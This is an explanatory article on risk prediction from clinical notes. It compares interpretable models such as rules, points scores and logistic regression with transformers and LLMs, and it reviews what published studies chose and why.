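# Interpretable models for predicting patient risk from clinical notes: why they are preferred and what accuracy they give up

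## What is risk prediction from clinical notes, and what makes a model interpretable?

Risk prediction from clinical notes uses the free text in patients' records to estimate how likely each patient is to die, return to hospital, attempt suicide or come to some other harm. The text comes from the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file that a hospital or practice keeps on each patient. Hospitals use the estimates for risk stratification, which means sorting patients by risk so that staff can direct care accordingly. Some models are simple enough for a person to check by hand, such as a list of rules, a points score or a short weighted sum. Others are neural networks, including large language models, with far too many internal numbers for anyone to follow. Both kinds can work from the same notes, and the choice between them depends on how much accuracy the simple models give up and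 what people gain from seeing how a model works.

Fraser Health, a health authority in British Columbia, runs a service in which nurses telephone patients about 48 hours after they leave hospital. The nurses cannot call everyone. *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization* (Du, Anada and colleagues, 2026) describes how a research assistant drew up the list during a trial in 2022. Each morning the assistant took the eligible patients from the discharge report and randomly selected up to 70, depending on how many nurses were working. Eligibility was based largely on the LACE index, a points score for the risk of readmission within 30 days that counts length of stay, acuity of admission, comorbidities (other illnesses) and emergency department visits.

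Suppose two women go home with the same LACE score. One has a husband who manages her tablets. The other lives alone and has become frail, and her daughter has told the ward nurse that she doubts her mother will cope. A nurse with time to call one of them would choose the second, but only after reading her notes, because the LACE index includes none of these facts.

The index uses structured data, the entries a computer can look up directly, such as diagnosis codes, laboratory values, prescriptions and dates. Clinical notes are the free text that nurses, doctors and other professionals write about a patient. *Extracting Social Determinants of Health from Inpatient Electronic Medical Records* (Martin, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in Calgary's hospital records and found that they can differ. More than twice as many patients had a language barrier recorded in their notes as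 in the structured fields, and 12% of the patients who lived alone according to their notes had a partner in the marital-status field.

Coded data also represent falls, frailty, delirium and similar syndromes of old age poorly, because these syndromes cut across the disease categories that hospitals use for coding (Guellil, Andres and colleagues, 2026, *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*). Much of the information about them is in discharge summaries and general practitioners' notes. Searching these for the word "fall" is not enough, because a note may mention a fall only to rule it out, refer to one from years ago, or describe an unsteady walk and leave the reader to draw the conclusion.

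### The parts of a prediction problem

*Use of unstructured text in prognostic clinical prediction models* (Seinen, Fridgeirsson and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review of 126 studies, sets out four parts of every risk prediction problem. The target population is the patients to whom the model applies, here adults leaving hospital. The outcome is the event to be predicted, such as an unplanned readmission. The prediction horizon is the future period in which the event counts, such as the next 30 days. The observation window is the period before the prediction from which the model may use information, such as the hospital stay up to discharge.

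Changing the population, outcome or horizon changes the prediction problem. Seinen and colleagues counted 82 combinations of the three among 145 prediction problems, and 58 of those combinations occurred only once. Accuracy figures from two studies are therefore seldom comparable, and it is more informative to compare two models on the same patients.

The observation window needs particular care with clinical notes, because clinicians write about what they expect to happen. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which patients would go home the day after elective spine surgery. For the patients who did, they kept only notes from the day of the operation, but those notes still contained phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow". A model that relies on such phrases is picking up the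 surgical team's plan, so it can look accurate without adding to what staff already know. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that some of this language is legitimate clinical planning, and filtering notes by timestamp cannot separate it from language that gives away the outcome. For 18 of the prediction problems that Seinen and colleagues reviewed, the study did not report its observation window.

### Predicting an event or identifying a condition

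The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, calls a model diagnostic if it estimates whether a condition is present and prognostic if it estimates whether an outcome will occur in the future. A clinical note can state that a patient has delirium, but it can't state that she will fall next month. Much of the literature on clinical text uses "prediction" for both diagnosis and prognosis.

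Research on suicide does not always separate predicting future events from identifying past or present ones. *Machine learning and the prediction of suicide in psychiatric populations* (Pigoni, Delvecchio and colleagues, 2024) reviews 81 studies. Some predicted later events, such as suicide attempts within one or six months of an emergency department visit, while others distinguished patients who had already attempted suicide from those who had not. *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes* (Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise groups work on suicidal thoughts with work on predicting crises under "screening". In sepsis research, *Sepsis prediction, early detection, and identification using clinical text for machine learning* (Yan, Gustad and Nytrø, 2021) at least names the tasks separately.

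A study's design can make it hard to say which task a model performs. In *Identification of suicidal behavior among psychiatrically hospitalized adolescents using natural language processing*, Carson, Mullin and colleagues (2019) asked young people on a psychiatric ward whether they had attempted suicide in the past 12 months, and trained a model on clinical notes from the year before their admission. The two periods nearly coincide, so a note from March may precede an attempt in June or follow one in January. The model can therefore draw on both warning signs and the aftermath of an attempt.

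Even in a study of future risk, a model can be credited with predicting an event that has already happened. Bentley, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Determining Distinct Suicide Attempts From Recurrent Electronic Health Record Codes*, warn that a diagnostic code counted as a future attempt may refer to an earlier one already among the model's predictors, which would make the model seem more accurate than it is. Seinen and colleagues left diagnostic and identification models out of their review, so it is a better guide to predicting future events than reviews that include them.

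### How researchers measure a risk model

Take six invented patients, with the risk of readmission that a model gave each of them and what happened in the next 30 days.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Back in hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | Yes |
| B | 0.50 | No |
| C | 0.40 | Yes |
| D | 0.20 | No |
| E | 0.15 | No |
| F | 0.05 | No |

The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one patient who came back and one who did not, in which the patient who came back had the higher predicted risk. Here two patients came back and four did not, which gives eight pairs. A ranks above all four patients who did not come back, and C ranks above D, E and F but not B. The ranking is therefore correct in seven of the eight pairs, for an AUROC of 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect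 ranking gives 1.

The AUROC depends only on how the model orders patients by risk. Halving every probability in the table would leave the AUROC at 0.875, but the predicted number of readmissions would fall from two, the number that occurred, to one. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% should have the outcome. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, or the reverse.

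To decide whom to call, a hospital also needs a threshold. If nurses call every patient with a predicted risk above 0.45, they call A and B. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome who are above the threshold, here one of two. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome who are below it, here three of four. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 would add a third call, to C.

All these figures depend on which patients the model is tested on. Internal validation uses patients from the population used to build the model. External validation uses patients from a hospital or system that supplied no training data; Van Calster and colleagues also count patients from a different period. Researchers do not always keep to this distinction, and Carson and colleagues describe a test on 15 patients held back from their own sample as external validation. The difference matters a good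 deal for models that use notes, because hospitals differ in their record systems and writing habits, and a model may rely on wording that another hospital does not use.

When a model is used on new patients, some measures of its performance may change while others don't. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) argues that if a new hospital differs only in its mix of patients, a well-calibrated prognostic model should keep its calibration while its AUROC changes, and a diagnostic model should keep its AUROC while its calibration changes. In the prognostic case, for example, a frail patient who lives alone may have the same risk in either hospital, but ranking patients by risk is harder where nearly all of them are frail and live alone. The argument assumes that the link between predictors and outcome is the same in both hospitals.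 That is a strong assumption for clinical notes, because the predictors are words and staff elsewhere may use them differently.

### Senses of "interpretable"

The word "interpretable" has no agreed definition. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that researchers used the term for several distinct ideas, often without saying which they meant, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined.

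In the strictest sense, a model is interpretable if a person can follow all of it. Lipton's test is whether someone could use the input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A short points score passes, since a nurse can add it up on paper. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, adds the rough limit from psychology that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. Lipton points out that a rule list, decision tree or linear model fails the test if it grows large enough, and that a compact neural network might be easier to follow.

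Using the text of clinical notes can give a model thousands of features. Seinen and colleagues found a median of 6,985 features when studies represented notes by the words or medical concepts in them. Nobody can keep that many weights in mind, even if the model only adds them up.

Even when a model is too large to read in full, a person may be able to see why one patient scored high. In a linear model over words, each word in the note moves the score by an amount anyone can look up. A nurse could read the ten largest contributions for the woman who lives alone, and find "alone" and "unsteady" among them, without knowing the thousands of weights that didn't affect her score. Similarly, a decision tree may be huge while the path one patient takes through it is short. Seinen and colleagues record separately whether a study shows which features matter across all predictions (global importance)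 or which ones contributed to a single patient's prediction (local importance).

Such a list helps only if its entries mean something. *xMICD* (2026), a paper on representing diagnosis codes, notes that even linear regression is hard to interpret when its features lack a clear meaning. A readable weight can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. In clinical notes, the weight on the word "daughter" could reflect help at home or a worried relative on the telephone.

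The remaining sense concerns black-box models, a term Rudin applies both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that a company keeps secret. A post hoc explanation is an account of such a model's prediction that a separate method produces after training. Cho and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the words of a note, and found that their neural network relied on "discharge" and "dc". Lipton observes that post hoc explanations do not require any sacrifice in predictive performance. Their faithfulness, or how far they reflect what drove the output, is a concern because an explanation can be plausible and wrong. A linear model and an explained neural network may look the same on a screen, since both can yield a list of words with a number beside each, but only the linear model calculates its prediction from those numbers. The neural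 network's numbers are another method's account of its calculation.

Rudin describes interpretability as a spectrum. At one end are models in which a person understands how all the variables work together, and at the other are models with a single light constraint, for example that the predicted risk must never fall as a certain variable rises. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its standard decision trees so that a person can still trace them, but where to set that limit is a judgement. Lipton concedes that what counts as a "reasonable" time to work through a model is also a judgement, though human cognition restricts the range.

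Whether a model is interpretable also depends on who is using it. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) reports Zhou and Danks's argument that a model is interpretable only for a specific audience, whether engineers, users or the people its output affects, and that each audience has its own goals. An engineer looking for leaked discharge phrases wants the full table of weights. The nurse with the call list wants to know why this patient is on it, and the patient may want to know whether a mistake in her notes put her there.

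## How do the two kinds of model turn a note into a risk score?

Suppose the full note on the woman who lives alone reads "72, lives alone, two falls this month, denies chest pain", and the hospital wants to estimate her risk of readmission within 30 days. Any model must first turn this text into numbers. An interpretable model uses numbers with a clear meaning, such as a 1 for a recent fall, and adds them up. A transformer, the type of neural network behind BERT and current large language models (LLMs), represents each word as hundreds of numbers with no clear individual meaning and recombines them many times to calculate the risk.

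### Finding facts with rules

The simplest method is a keyword rule, which sets a feature called "falls" to 1 if the note contains that word. A regular expression is a search pattern that can cover several forms of a word at once. The pattern `fall(s|en)?|fell` matches "fall", "falls", "fallen" and "fell", but it also matches the first four letters of "fallopian" unless it is changed to require that the word end there. Writing rules involves many small fixes like this. The rule in *Combining Free Text and Structured Electronic Medical Record Entries*, a study of detecting acute respiratory infections, had 186 search strings for the symptoms, including synonyms and common misspellings. It flagged a visit if the notes mentioned at least two of the symptoms without negating them. That rule identifies an illness the patient already has, but a risk model can get its features from similar rules.

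Clinicians may write "shortness of breath" or "dyspnea" for the same symptom. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a collection of medical vocabularies from the US National Library of Medicine, groups these names under one concept with its own identifier. A program that maps phrases to UMLS concepts can therefore give a model one feature for the symptom, whichever name the clinician used. In the review by Seinen and colleagues, 30 models used extracted concepts, and 11 of those used a program called MetaMap.

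*An overview of MetaMap* (Aronson and Lang, 2010) describes how the program divides text into phrases, generates variants of each word, and retrieves candidate UMLS names that match some or all of a phrase. MetaMap then scores each candidate from 0 to 1,000 based on whether the match includes the phrase's main word, how much the matched words differ from the original ones, how much of the phrase the match covers, and how many separate pieces it is in. For "obstructive sleep apnea", MetaMap finds 11 candidates, and the best one scores 1,000. Aronson and Lang think ambiguity may be the program's greatest weakness. For instance, "discharge" in a hospital note can mean going home or fluid from a wound, and only the surrounding words show which meaning is intended.

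cTAKES is an open-source alternative built specifically for clinical notes. *Comparison of MetaMap and cTAKES for entity extraction in clinical notes* (Reátegui and Ratté, 2018) tested both programs on notes in which people had marked the diseases by hand. After related concepts were grouped, MetaMap had an average F-score of 0.88 and cTAKES 0.89. An F-score of 1 would mean that a program found every disease and reported no false ones.

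The woman's note mentions "chest pain", but she has none, so the term's negation must be detected too. *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) introduced NegEx, an algorithm that uses nearby phrases to decide whether a medical term is negated. Phrases such as "denies", "no" and "without" negate a term that follows them with at most five words in between. A few, such as "unlikely", negate a term that comes before them. NegEx also ignores a list of phrases that look like negations but aren't, such as "gram negative", which describes a type of bacteria.

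In the woman's note, "denies" comes directly before "chest pain", so NegEx marks the chest pain as absent but not the falls. This result depends on the order of the nurse's words. If the nurse had written "denies chest pain, two falls this month", NegEx would have marked the falls as absent too, because it discards commas and "falls" comes within five words of "denies".

The five-word limit makes NegEx miss some absent terms but reduces the number it wrongly marks as absent. An earlier rule at the University of Pittsburgh negated every term between the negation phrase and the end of the sentence. On 1,000 sentences from discharge summaries, that rule identified 88% of the terms that physicians had judged absent, while NegEx identified 78%, partly because some lists of absent symptoms ran past the limit. But when NegEx marked a term as absent, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 68%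 for the earlier rule. NegEx was especially error-prone with the word "not". For example, it treats "This is not the source of the infection" the same way as "This is not an infection", although only the second sentence rules out an infection.

*ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended the method to cover when a condition occurred and who had it. "History" marks a condition as past, "if" marks it as hypothetical, and "mother" assigns it to someone else. A word such as "presenting" ends the reach of "history" or "mother", so in "History of COPD, presenting with shortness of breath" only COPD, a chronic lung disease, counts as past. In 90 emergency department reports, a physician marked 1,620 mentions of conditions relevant to respiratory illness and judged 773, nearly half, to be negated. A program that counted every mention would have recorded hundreds of symptoms that these patients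 did not have.

ConText found 97% of the negated mentions but only 67% of those that referred to the past. For example, the physician classed the pain in "When he sits up in bed, he develops pain in the chest" as a past condition, although no word in the sentence signals this. Other errors were easier to fix. ConText missed some negations because its list lacked "denying", a word that anyone who noticed the gap could add.

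### Counting words

Rules require someone to decide in advance which facts matter. A bag-of-words model avoids that decision by giving every word in the vocabulary its own feature, which records how often the word occurs in the note. Any one note contains only a small part of the vocabulary, so most of its features are zero, and the representation is called sparse. *Predicting Clinical Events Based on Raw Text* (Roussinov, Conkie and colleagues, 2022) uses a model of this type to predict death and readmission from discharge summaries, and keeps every word that occurs in at least 10 documents. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* (Levy, Levis and colleagues, 2026) counts pairs of adjacent words as well as single words, and drops any term that appears in fewer than 1% or more than 90% of documents.

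Raw counts give common words a lot of influence. TF-IDF corrects for this by multiplying a word's count in the note by a measure of its rarity:

tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / df(t))

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times word t occurs in note d, N is the number of notes, and df(t) is the number of notes that contain t. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 notes, of which 500 contain "falls" and 6,000 contain "pain". With natural logarithms, one occurrence of "falls" gets a value of ln(20), or about 3.0, and one occurrence of "pain" gets about 0.5. A word that occurs in every note gets zero.

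York University's lecture slides *Vector Space Model* point out that a document with ten occurrences of a word may be more relevant than a document with one, but not ten times more. A common variant therefore replaces the count, tf, with 1 + log(tf). FreeDiscovery's *Feature extraction* lists this variant among the options in its text-analysis software. Either way, the model counts mentions rather than events. The woman's two falls produce one occurrence of "falls", while a note that describes a single fall in three places produces three.

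A bag-of-words also discards word order, so "patient worried, daughter calm" and "daughter worried, patient calm" have identical counts. Counting word pairs recovers a little of the order. The woman's note contains the pair "denies chest", and a model could learn a negative weight for it that offsets the positive weight on "chest pain". This works only for negations that are close to the symptom and common enough to have their own feature. It also fails if the developers first delete frequent function words, as they often do to reduce noise. Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues note that most negation phrases are on the standard deletion lists of search systems.

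### Adding up the evidence

Whether the features come from rules or from counts, a linear model multiplies each one by a weight and adds the results to a constant called the intercept:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Logistic regression then converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The table below uses three features, each set to 1 if the fact is present and 0 if it is absent, with invented weights. One column shows the calculation for a program that finds "chest pain" but misses "denies", and the other shows it for a program that handles the negation.

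| | Weight | Negation ignored | Negation handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Falls | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Lives alone | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Chest pain | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Sum (z) | | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Risk (p) | | 33% | 18% |

Overlooking one word raises the estimate by 15 percentage points. If nurses called every patient with a risk above 25%, this error alone would put the woman on the call list, possibly in place of someone else. But a nurse who looked at the calculation would see an entry for chest pain, compare it with the note, and know what had gone wrong.

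Each weight also has a fixed meaning, because it multiplies the odds of the event by a constant. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. For falls, the constant is e^0.9, or about 2.5, whatever else a patient's note contains.

Training sets the weights so that the predicted risks fit what happened to past patients. With thousands of words to choose from, some will have gone with readmission purely by chance, and an unrestricted model would give them weights as well. An L1 penalty, also known as the lasso, counters this by charging for the total size of the weights. Training then minimises

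−(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where n is the number of past patients, yᵢ is 1 if patient i came back and 0 if not, pᵢ is the risk the model gives that patient, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The part before the plus sign is small when the model gave high probabilities to what actually happened. The part after it grows by λ for every unit of weight. A word therefore keeps a weight of exactly zero unless moving away from zero would improve the fit by more than λ per unit. Raising λ leaves fewer words in the model. An L2 penalty, which charges for the squares of the weights, also shrinks them but rarely makes any of them exactly zero, because the square of a very small weight costs almost nothing.

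To get a points score that staff can add up on paper, developers divide the weights by a common unit and round. With a unit of 0.3, falls are worth 3 points, living alone 2, and chest pain 3 (rounded up from 2.67). A printed table converts the total into a risk:

| Total points | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 6 | 23% |
| 8 | 35% |

The woman has 5 points and a risk of 18%, as before. A patient with all three features gets a risk of 35%, compared with 33% from the unrounded model. Rounding also gives falls and chest pain the same number of points. A unit of 0.1 would have kept them different, but staff would then have to add points of 9, 6 and 8.

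### When a linear model stops being readable

A model with three weights can be printed on a card, but sparse text models typically have thousands. Even after an L1 penalty has removed most of the words, a reader can easily misinterpret the ones that remain.

When words occur together, the way a model divides weight between them can be arbitrary. Suppose "falls" and "unsteady" appeared the same number of times as each other in every note. A model with a weight of 0.9 on "falls" and 0 on "unsteady" would make the same predictions as one with the weights swapped, or with 0.45 on each. The L1 penalty would also be the same, because the weights add up to 0.9 in each case. Nothing in the data favours any of these models, but a clinician who saw only the first might conclude that unsteadiness doesn't matter.

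In practice, two words seldom appear in exactly the same notes, so the data usually favour one over the other. But the difference can be so small that another sample of patients from the same hospital would reverse the choice, which changes the list of selected words while the predictions stay nearly the same. Developers can check for this by refitting the model on many random resamples of the patients and counting how often each word is selected. They could also switch to an L2 penalty, which would split the weight evenly between two words that appear in exactly the same notes, but nearly every word would then stay in the model.

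A weight may also reflect how staff write notes. If nurses ask about living arrangements only when they are already worried about a patient, the weight on "lives alone" partly measures their worry. If the hospital made the question routine, the phrase would appear in many more notes and predict less, even though living alone would be as risky as before. The amount staff write can also be informative, because they write more about patients who use more care. Levy and colleagues left out patients with more than six times the average number of notes so that these heavy users of care would not bias the model.

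This means that a table of weights is a poor guide to what causes readmission, and that two equally good models can make different factors look important. A person can still check the arithmetic for one patient.

A model with fewer features is not necessarily easier to read. Seinen and colleagues found a median of only 200 features in models with dense text representations, which turn a note into a short list of numbers that are nearly all non-zero. In many of these representations, including those that transformers produce, the numbers do not correspond to any word or fact.

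### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer first splits the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a list of numbers, called a vector, and adds information about the token's position in the note. At this stage, apart from the position information, "pain" has the same vector whether the patient reports pain or denies it.

Attention is the step that brings in the context. For each token, the model gives every token in the note a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to mix the vectors. In the simplified form that Roussinov and colleagues give, the new vector for token i is

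v′ᵢ = tanh(W · Σₜ αₜvₜ), where αₜ = softmax(vᵢ · W′ · vₜ)

Each token in the note has a vector vₜ, and W and W′ are tables of weights that the model learns in training. Softmax turns the scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1.

Suppose that for the token "pain" the scores are 2 for "denies", 1 each for "chest" and "pain", and 0 for "falls", ignoring other tokens. The shares are then 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. More than half of the new vector for "pain" comes from "denies", so it differs from the vector that "reports chest pain" would produce. Each layer repeats the operation with different weights, and by the last layer every vector can carry information from the whole text.

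To get a prediction, developers commonly add an artificial token, called the classification token, to the start of the text. They feed its final vector into a small output layer, which calculates a weighted sum of the vector's numbers and converts it into a probability. This last step is in effect a logistic regression whose inputs are those numbers rather than the interpretable model's features, such as falls and living alone.

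The weights come from two rounds of training. Developers first pretrain the model on a large body of text, typically by having it fill in missing words. They then fine-tune it, adjusting its weights on labelled examples of the task. Roussinov and colleagues started with Clinical BERT, a version of BERT that other researchers had trained further on intensive care records from a Boston hospital, and fine-tuned it on discharge summaries labelled with the patients' outcomes.

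Fine-tuning takes a lot of computing power, and a hospital may not have enough on machines approved for patient data. Levy and colleagues cite this limit as one reason they left their models' weights unchanged. They ran clinical notes on US veterans through three pretrained transformers, averaged each note's token vectors into one list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, and trained a separate classifier on the embeddings. The classifier used gradient-boosted trees, a series of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it.

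For comparison, Levy and colleagues also trained gradient-boosted trees on word counts. The features in this model have names, but it is not interpretable in the way a short weighted sum is, because each word's effect depends on which other words are present and is spread across many trees. How a model represents the text and how it combines the features are separate choices, and a person can follow the calculation only if both are simple.

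### Fitting long notes into the model

Attention compares every token with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. BERT and its early clinical versions accept at most 512 tokens, or about 262,000 pairs. The average discharge summary in the data that Roussinov and colleagues used has about 2,000 tokens, which would make 4 million pairs, 15 times as many.

One solution is to keep only part of the text. Earlier work on ordinary documents, such as film and restaurant reviews, got the best results by keeping the first 128 and last 382 tokens. Roussinov and colleagues found that this did not hold for discharge summaries, where all parts were almost equally important for prediction. They cut each summary into segments, ran every segment through the transformer and tried several ways of combining the results, including averaging the segments' classification vectors,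 taking the largest value at each position across the vectors, and passing the vectors in sequence to a second neural network. The choice of method affected accuracy considerably.

Splitting a text into segments can separate words that belong together. If one segment ends after "denies" and the next begins with "chest pain", attention cannot connect them. Levy and colleagues reduced this risk by overlapping their segments. Averaging also dilutes rare information. If one segment in four mentions the woman's falls, that segment makes up only a quarter of the average.

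The same dilution can happen across a patient's notes. Levy and colleagues calculated a probability for each note and averaged these to score the patient. Their dataset contained roughly 200 notes for every patient in the highest-risk group, so a single alarming note could have little effect on the score if the model used most of a patient's notes.

Later models accept longer texts. Clinical Longformer and Clinical BigBird, the other two transformers in that study, take up to 4,096 tokens. They reduce computation by comparing each token mainly with its neighbours, and BigBird adds some comparisons with randomly chosen tokens. Current LLMs accept far more text, enough for many notes at once.

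### Asking a language model for a risk

An LLM can produce a risk score without training on any labelled patients, which researchers call zero-shot use. (Levy and colleagues apply the term to transformers whose weights they left unchanged, but their classifier did learn from labelled patients.) A user gives the LLM the note and asks for a one-word answer to whether the patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. To generate that answer, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next.

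Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.27 and "no" 0.63, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. Dividing 0.27 by 0.90, the combined probability of the two answers, gives a risk of 30%. This is the probability of the word "yes" rather than "no", and nothing in the calculation makes it match the share of similar patients who return to hospital. Rephrasing the question may also change it. A hospital would have to check the score's calibration on its own patients before choosing a threshold for calls.

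The user could also ask the LLM to write a percentage. The LLM would generate it as a sequence of tokens, so it might write "20%" even though the yes-or-no question gave 30%. Any reasons it writes are generated the same way and may not describe how it arrived at the number.

Developers can fine-tune an LLM on labelled patients too. Because an LLM has billions of weights, they often leave these fixed and train a small number of added ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation. Rao and colleagues describe its use on psychiatric notes for tasks such as proofreading and identifying substance use.

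### What context adds and why no weight can be read off

Word counts give a model much the same evidence from "her sister died after a fall", "no falls since 2019" and "fell twice on the ward". A transformer can in principle tell them apart, because its vector for "fall" or "fell" reflects surrounding words such as "sister", "no" or "2019". It can also pick up the order of events, such as whether the falls began before or after a new prescription. Rules like those in ConText handle some of these distinctions, but someone has to think of each phrase beforehand, while a transformer can learn from examples that no rule covers.

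A model that can represent context does not always use it well. On full discharge summaries, the transformer that Roussinov and colleagues tested did no better than a simpler neural network that averages the vectors of words and short phrases, though it did do better on shorter segments. Preprocessing can also remove context from the text. Levy and colleagues removed punctuation and common function words from their notes before extracting features. If this kind of clean-up deletes "no" and "not", a transformer cannot recover the negation.

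BERT's use of context also makes its calculation hard to follow. In the logistic regression, replacing "denies" with "reports" in the woman's note would switch on one feature and add 0.8 to the sum, and falls would still contribute 0.9. In BERT, the same edit changes the vectors of all the other tokens, including "falls" and "alone". BERT has no fixed number for what a fall adds to the risk, because it applies the same weight tables to every token and none of the weights is specific to falls.

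The output layer is no easier to interpret. A person could look up its weight on any of the 768 numbers, but that number has no agreed meaning, and thousands of different notes could give it the same value. Levy and colleagues trained trees on averaged embeddings, which ruled out the usual methods for tracing a prediction back through a neural network to individual words. A hospital can still measure what "two falls this month" contributed to this woman's score by deleting the phrase and running the model again, but the same phrase could have a different effect in the next patient's note.

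## Do interpretable models dominate, and is interpretability the reason?

Interpretable models are common in risk prediction from clinical notes, but they do not dominate it. In the largest review of the subject, logistic regression was the most popular method but made up only about a quarter of the models. Rule-based methods are far more common in other research on clinical notes, most of which extracts facts the notes already state. Some researchers choose simple models because people can follow them, but others may choose them because they have little data or computing power, or because logistic regression is customary in their field.

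### What the reviews counted

Seinen and colleagues reviewed only models that predict future events, in any medical specialty. Rao and colleagues reviewed work on psychiatric notes, and *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* (Kayira and colleagues, 2026) covers work on cancer patients' notes. Both of these last two reviews include many studies that don't predict anything.

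| Review | Publication dates | Studies | Most common methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seinen and colleagues | 2005 to March 2021 | 126 | Logistic regression (27% of models that used text), recurrent neural networks (13%), random forests and other tree methods (10%) |
| Rao and colleagues | 2021 to 2025 | 101 | Rules (36 studies), rules combined with machine learning (34), deep learning (15), traditional machine learning (10), LLMs (6) |
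| Kayira and colleagues | 2014 to March 2024 | 226 | Rules (112 studies), medical vocabularies (87), classical machine learning (87), neural networks other than transformers (53); many studies used several |

The 27% in the first row is 49 of 184 models, and it probably understates how often researchers use simple models. Seinen and colleagues recorded only the best-performing model of each type for each prediction problem, so a logistic regression that lost to a neural network on the same data does not appear. They also excluded studies in which researchers decided in advance which facts to look for in the notes, such as smoking status, including 28 studies at the last stage of screening. Short rule lists and points scores usually start from facts that someone has picked, so the review would have missed many of them.

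However, many of these logistic regressions were probably too large to follow in full. The figure also pools two different periods. Until 2017, most models combined word counts or similar features with traditional methods. The use of neural networks and the dense representations that suit them rose quickly from 2018, and 79% of the studies date from that year or later. The review ends before LLMs came into wide use.

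If researchers chose logistic regression mainly so that people could see how it reaches its predictions, their papers should explain those predictions. Seinen and colleagues found that studies reported which features mattered across all patients for 64 of the 145 prediction problems (44%). Studies reported what contributed to a single patient's prediction for only nine problems (6%), although a nurse with a call list needs that information.

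Rao and colleagues found much more use of rules, which they attribute to interpretability. However, they recorded each of the 101 studies' data source, task, method and psychiatric condition, but not why the researchers chose the method. The explanation is therefore their own interpretation of the field. They also give other reasons, including that rules work with small datasets and that deep learning suffers from a shortage of data.

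The 34 hybrid studies in that review are hard to classify as interpretable or not, because a typical hybrid uses rules to find facts in the notes and then gives those facts to a trained model. A person can check the facts, but the model may be a neural network or a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The tasks also vary. Rao and colleagues list the results of ten example studies, two for each type of method, and only two predict a later event. One used traditional machine learning to predict suicide after discharge from psychiatric care, and the other used deep learning to predict mental health crises. The two rule-based examples identify symptoms after COVID-19 and describe suicidality in patients with eating disorders.

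In the cancer review, 174 of the 226 studies extracted information, and 115 of them did nothing else. Only 14 predicted a future event, such as the return of a tumour. Rules suit extraction because the answer is in the text. If a rule identifies a patient as having stage II cancer, a doctor can check the sentence in the note. To predict a future event, a developer also has to learn from past patients how much weight to give each fact. Kayira and colleagues report that studies that used extracted information for a further task almost always used classical machine learning for that task. This category includes logistic regression, but support vector machines and tree-based methods were both more common.

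Even for extraction, only 27 of the 112 studies that used rules relied on them alone. In the others, researchers often used rules to prepare the notes for another model or clean up its output.

### Practical reasons for choosing a simple model

Small datasets can explain much of the preference for rules in extraction. In the cancer review, 161 studies used notes from a single institution, and the median training set had 838 documents. In 181 studies, people labelled the documents by hand, which is slow. Rules need labelled examples only for testing, whereas neural networks also need them for training.

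This explanation is weaker for risk prediction, because hospitals already record deaths and readmissions, so nobody has to read the notes to label the outcomes. The median dataset in the review by Seinen and colleagues had 17,973 observations, and the median share with the outcome was 14%. Rare outcomes such as suicide attempts require far more patients, but the large health systems that study them often have millions.

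Limited computing power has directly affected some studies. Bayramli, Castro and colleagues, whose work on suicide attempts is described below, trained a simple model on 1.6 million patients but had only enough computing power to train a random forest on 140,000. Limited computing power was also one reason Levy and colleagues did not fine-tune their transformers. Yet only one of the 226 cancer studies listed computational demands as a difficulty. The problem may be uncommon, or researchers without the hardware may never have attempted a large model and so had nothing to report.

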